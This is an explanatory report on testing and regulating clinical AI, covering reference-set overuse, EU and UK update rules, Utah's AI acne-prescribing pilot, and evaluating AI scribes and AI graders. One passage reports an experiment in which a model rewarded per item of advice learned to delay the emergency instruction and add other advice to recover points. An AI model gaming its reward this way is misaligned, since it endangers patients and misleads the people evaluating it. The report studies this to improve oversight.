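A reference set is an independent test only while its cases have no influence on the model. Even developers who never train on the cases can break this rule by using them to choose between versions. Suppose a vendor builds 20 versions that each detect 90 per cent of cancers, tests them all on the same 200 cancers and releases the one with the best score. If the versions make unrelated errors, the winner will score about 94 per cent by luck but detect only about 90 per cent of new cancers. Real versions share many of their errors, so the exaggeration would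 usually be smaller.

Something similar can happen over several years of updates. The vendor learns that version 3 did badly on small tumours in the reference set, changes the training to correct this, and tests version 4 on the same tumours. The score rises partly because the model has improved and partly because the developers have adapted it to those cases. The FDA asks vendors that reuse test data how they will prevent this, but leaves the method to them.

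The safest but most expensive method is to test each update on new cases. A cheaper one is to have an outside body keep the cases and tell the vendor only whether the version passed. Each result still reveals a little about the cases, so the body should regularly replace some of them.

A hospital's own reference set stays useful longer if the vendor never sees it. But when a test reveals missed bleeds, the hospital should, for its patients' sake, send those scans to the vendor so that it can correct the fault. The hospital should then mark those scans as used and find new ones of the same kind, because the next version's success on the old scans will show only that the vendor fixed those cases.

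### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and included them in the first assessment and the technical documentation. The Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned in that first assessment, so the exemption also covers systems that do not keep learning.

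Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems used in certain listed fields and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Zanon Diaz and colleagues, who use the earlier dates, explain that the rules cover systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor with an older model may therefore have a reason to delay redesigning it.

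EU medical device law already applies, and for many devices it requires a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses products for the European market) to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no equivalent of the American provision on predetermined change control plans, so a change that does not count as substantial under the AI Act may still need the notified body's approval.

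A vendor could thus release an update in Boston under its plan while hospitals in Lyon wait for approval of the same version. Hospitals that compare their results, or rely on a published study, need to check which version each site used. IMDRF's principles are meant to bring national rules closer together, but they are not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, has agreed on five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada and published them as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles are meant to align the three countries' approaches, but they do not change British law. A vendor with an FDA-authorised plan should not assume that it can release the same updates in Britain without further approval, and a British hospital should ask what legal basis the vendor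 has for supplying each new version.

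## Generative AI: prescribing in Utah and note-writing in hospitals

Testers can compare a risk score with a stored answer, but a generative model writes new text each time, and more than one version can be right. This matters more when the model can write more freely. A system that began prescribing in Utah in October 2026 chooses from a short list of acne treatments, so a doctor can mark each choice right or wrong. AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient, can write almost anything.

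### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, an American company, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions and refills for acne treatments applied to the skin. This is outpatient care, for adults who use an app instead of visiting a clinic. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can select only preapproved treatments. It does not prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne. A physician checks less as the pilot goes on:

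| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the second stage includes 500 patients, not counting those in the first stage, while Becker's Hospital Review reports that it ends with the 500th patient overall, as in the table.

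Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for the company for 12 months. It is expressly not an endorsement, and the company may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm its AI causes. The state can extend such agreements twice, by a year each time, according to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive only its own rules. She asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

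Practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design before the state approved it. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. They may have disagreed with nearly 4 in every 100, and the figure does not show whether those disagreements were harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes.

### What a run without errors proves

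Suppose the physician finds no serious error, such as a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, among the first 100 patients. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of treating n patients in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

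The bound is about 3 per cent after 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500. So when the physician stops approving prescriptions in advance, the AI could still be making a serious mistake for one patient in 34. An unsafe system could also pass by luck:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
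| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

The first stage is therefore good at catching frequent errors but can easily miss occasional ones. That may be acceptable for mild acne, since a patient can usually stop using a cream the next day, but the same 100 cases would be weak evidence for letting an AI prescribe a blood thinner.

The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every serious error. If the physician sees the AI's choice first and leaves half of its mistakes uncorrected, much as doctors left errors in AI contours, both bounds double. The bounds are also much looser for any one group of patients. If ten of the first 100 patients have dark skin, on which redness can be harder to see in a photograph, ten correct prescriptions are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent in that group.

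Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a stricter count. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can act alone, and reviewers then sample about 10 per cent. If those 250 contain no serious errors, the bound on the serious-error rate is 1.2 per cent for that class. Counting each class separately is sensible, because in a combined count, correct renewals of other medicines could mask a fault that affects only blood-pressure drugs.

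It is also slow. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that a practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request. In April, Utah's medical licensing board had recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient.

How soon Nolla's third stage catches a fault depends on how many prescriptions the physician samples. Suppose the AI issues 200 a week, the physician samples 20, and a new fault makes one prescription in 100 wrong. Each week, the sample has an 18 per cent chance of including a wrong prescription. On average, the fault would last five or six weeks and affect about 11 patients before the physician saw one of the wrong prescriptions.

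### Replacing the model at patient 400

An error-free run is evidence only about the version that produced it. If Nolla replaced its model after 400 patients without a serious error, the old model's serious-error rate would probably be below 0.75 per cent, but the new model would have no record. At the 500th patient, the physician would switch from daily reviews to a weekly sample. The new model would have treated only 100 people by then, and even if it had made no serious errors, its rate could only be said to be probably below 3 per cent.

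Whether Nolla needs permission for such a change depends on its proposal, which the agreement incorporates as a schedule. The company must follow the testing protocols in the proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. If the proposal specifies the model, Nolla needs the state's consent to replace it. If the proposal specifies only the service and the stages of review, the company could argue that a new model leaves the proposal unchanged. The state can avoid this argument by tying the patient count to a numbered version of the model.

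Starting again from zero after every small update would be excessive. The company could run the first 400 patients' photographs and data through the new model and find the patients for whom it chose a different treatment. A physician who did not know which model had made which choice would then review those cases. If only a handful of choices differed and the new ones were at least as good, most of the old model's record could reasonably count toward the new one. If the two models often chose differently, the pilot should return to its first stage. The comparison is possible because the AI chooses from a list, so any two choices are either the same or different.

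Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that Utah's AI office published on 24 November. For every AI tool, a hospital would have to record which version is running, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output and who is told when it fails. The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician judging the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or giving a clinician too many outputs to judge properly would not count. By that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. The state would allow AI to diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

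Federal policy is moving the other way. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December 2026 certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. Hospitals that want this information for a specification will have to ask for it in the contract. Some Utah hospitals may soon have their own results to compare. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state has signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back.

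### Why scribes are harder to test

A scribe turns the consultation into a transcript, and a language model uses it to write a note for the doctor to correct and sign. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Testing 500 cases without finding a serious error cannot rule out a serious error rate of 0.6 per cent, which at that volume would mean more than 6,000 notes with serious errors every week.

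Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note would be dangerous even if every sentence in it were true. The doctor may not notice the omission when signing, because there is no false sentence to spot.

Two good notes about the same visit may have few sentences in common, so a tester cannot grade one by comparing it word for word with the other. Instead, clinicians can list the facts that any acceptable note must contain, such as the chest-pain advice or a medicine the patient has stopped taking, and the tester can check the note for each one. This works for questions with a definite answer, but competent doctors can disagree about whether a note is complete enough. For questions of that kind, Abou Mrad and colleagues would report where a grader's marks fall within the range of the clinicians'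 own. An acceptance test should set strict pass marks only for questions with a definite answer.

The same recording can also produce different notes, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If a scribe drops the chest-pain advice one time in ten, a tester who runs the recording once has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Physicists face a milder form of this problem with breast-screening AI, whose score for a phantom changes from one exposure to the next. They can average the scores, but notes can't be averaged, so the tester has to count how often each important fact is missing.

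The company that sells an AI scribe may not make the language model inside it. If the model's developer releases a new version, the notes can change even though the scribe's name and screens stay the same.

### Fixing the version and running the cases again

Before testing a scribe, a hospital has to establish exactly what it is testing. Abou Mrad and colleagues list what a team should fix before it tests an AI grader, including the model version, the full instructions, any example answers, the way inputs are prepared and the settings that control randomness. A hospital could use the same list for a scribe, adding the speech-recognition software and its own note templates. A vendor that will not reveal its instructions could still supply an identifying code that changes whenever any of these items changes, like the checksum that protects a radiotherapy beam model.

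The hospital can then keep a reference set of recordings, either acted or made with patients' consent, each with a list of the essential facts. At commissioning, it runs every recording through the software several times and stores the share of notes that omit each fact. After an update, it repeats the test. The recordings should include what makes local consultations difficult, such as regional accents, interpreters and relatives who answer for the patient.

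Staying on a fixed version gives a hospital time to do this, but only until the developer retires that model. The hospital therefore still needs a contract that keeps the old version available for a period after the new one is released.

The main burden is the time clinicians spend grading. Forty recordings run five times each produce 200 notes. At three minutes a note, grading them takes ten hours, and a hospital might have to repeat the work every month. That is why having another AI model grade the notes is appealing.

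### How well AI graders agree with clinicians

An AI grader, or "AI judge", marks another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues collected evidence suggesting that these graders are much better at detecting wrong information in a note than missing information. In one study, eight grader designs detected added or altered content well. But when the researchers deleted a fact from a note, the graders were only slightly better than chance at telling the shortened version from the original. Telling the grader to check for completeness did not solve the problem, but making it look for each fact in the transcript, one at a time, partly did.

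The results of AI grading also depend on the rating scale. In an evaluation of a decision-support tool for children's medicine, AI graders agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. When they could only pass or fail an answer, they passed 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

A high rate of agreement can conceal this. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct two cases in which a grader disagrees with clinicians about 10 notes out of 100:

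| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes, according to clinicians | 50 | 5 |
| Unsafe notes the grader catches | 45 | 0 |
| Safe notes it wrongly fails | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement with clinicians | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

In ordinary use serious faults should be rare, so the right-hand column is closer to what a hospital faces. A vendor that offers "90 per cent agreement with doctors" as evidence should also say how many unsafe notes its grader graded and how many of those the grader missed.

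Clinicians' judgments are an imperfect standard too. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the reference.

Published error rates for scribes are hard to compare. In a 2026 audit of three commercial scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues, the grader confirmed 9.3 per cent of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0 per cent under another, with nothing else changed. A hospital choosing between two scribes should run both on the same recordings and grade them in the same way, rather than compare the vendors' error rates.

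Using several AI graders may not help much, because they can share a mistake, as the two planners in Edinburgh did when they made the same calculation. In the children's medicine study, panels of different models matched the physicians no better than the best single model did, and the models agreed more with each other than with the physicians.

AI graders should check large numbers of notes for invented or altered content, while clinicians concentrate on omissions. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the notes that the grader passed, without seeing its assessment, because it may have missed faults. If they read 100 such notes and find nothing serious, the 3 per cent bound applies again. Researchers often skip expert checks. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI graders, 13 had none, and the others used a median of three experts.

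### When the grades choose the next version

Developers also use AI graders to decide which version to release, so a grader's blind spots can shape the product. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe this as evaluation becoming intervention. For example, one set of instructions might make a scribe omit safety advice in 2 notes out of 100 and invent a detail in 4, while a second set makes it omit the advice in 10 and invent a detail in 1. A grader that detects only inventions will score the second set higher, although faulty notes rise from 6 to 11.

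Something similar happened in experiments. One model earned points for each item of good advice in a medical consultation. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points by adding other advice. Judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In another study, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI grader and 13.1 according to another. They also reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. These studies did not follow real patients, so they show that the problem exists but not how much harm it does.

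As a remedy, Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a separate test. Assessors compare the new version with the one it would replace, on cases not used during development. These assessors took no part in developing the AI grader or choosing the new version, and they do not know which version wrote each note or how the grader scored it. This comparison and a monitored release may be enough for a small change that is easy to reverse, but a far-reaching change needs a trial in the clinic. If an update falls under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer would document the independent test as part of that plan.

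Those who proposed these requirements say that someone still has to test whether they are practical. A vendor that adjusts its instructions every week could not recruit a new panel of doctors each time, but it could combine small adjustments into a monthly release and test that. Hospitals would also have fewer versions to follow.

Once the scribe is in use, the hospital has to monitor the grader as well. It can keep a set of old notes that clinicians have marked and regularly have the grader mark them again. If the grader's marks change, the grader has changed. If they stay the same but clinicians find more faults in new notes, the cause is more likely a change in the scribe or the consultations. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest tracking disagreements between the clinicians and the grader on a CUSUM chart.

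### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a paper setting out its early thinking on generative medical devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The comment period closed on 19 October.

The FDA is considering a competence test loosely modelled on how hospitals and licensing bodies assess clinicians, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A device would first be tested on benchmarks outside the clinic, and its performance would then be confirmed clinically. Monitoring after release would be stricter for riskier devices, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

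Competence tests suit devices that can respond to thousands of different questions, because no manufacturer could test every answer. But a vendor can replace a model overnight, which can't happen to a doctor who has passed an examination, so a model's result should apply only to the version tested. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the FDA's paper partly addresses this by suggesting that modified devices could be retested on the benchmarks. Commissioning would let each hospital decide what a licensed model may do there, just as hospitals already decide which procedures a licensed doctor may perform.

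The paper also considers letting the developer of a general-purpose model file information about it with the agency. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for use in any device, and each device maker would still have to show independently that its product was safe and effective. The file could make it easier to trace what is inside a scribe or a prescribing system, but it would help hospitals only if developers had to announce each new version and device makers had to tell hospitals about it.

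Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the FDA would expect AI graders to be as independent as human assessors. The agency also asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another AI. The paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when an AI grader has chosen the update.

There is also no agreed pass mark. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a Newsweek conference in New York whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, according to Tanner. Hospitals that buy AI scribes may have even less guidance, because the FDA's paper concerns medical devices and software that only drafts notes may not count as one. If it doesn't, the hospital's own test could be the first by anyone independent of the vendor.
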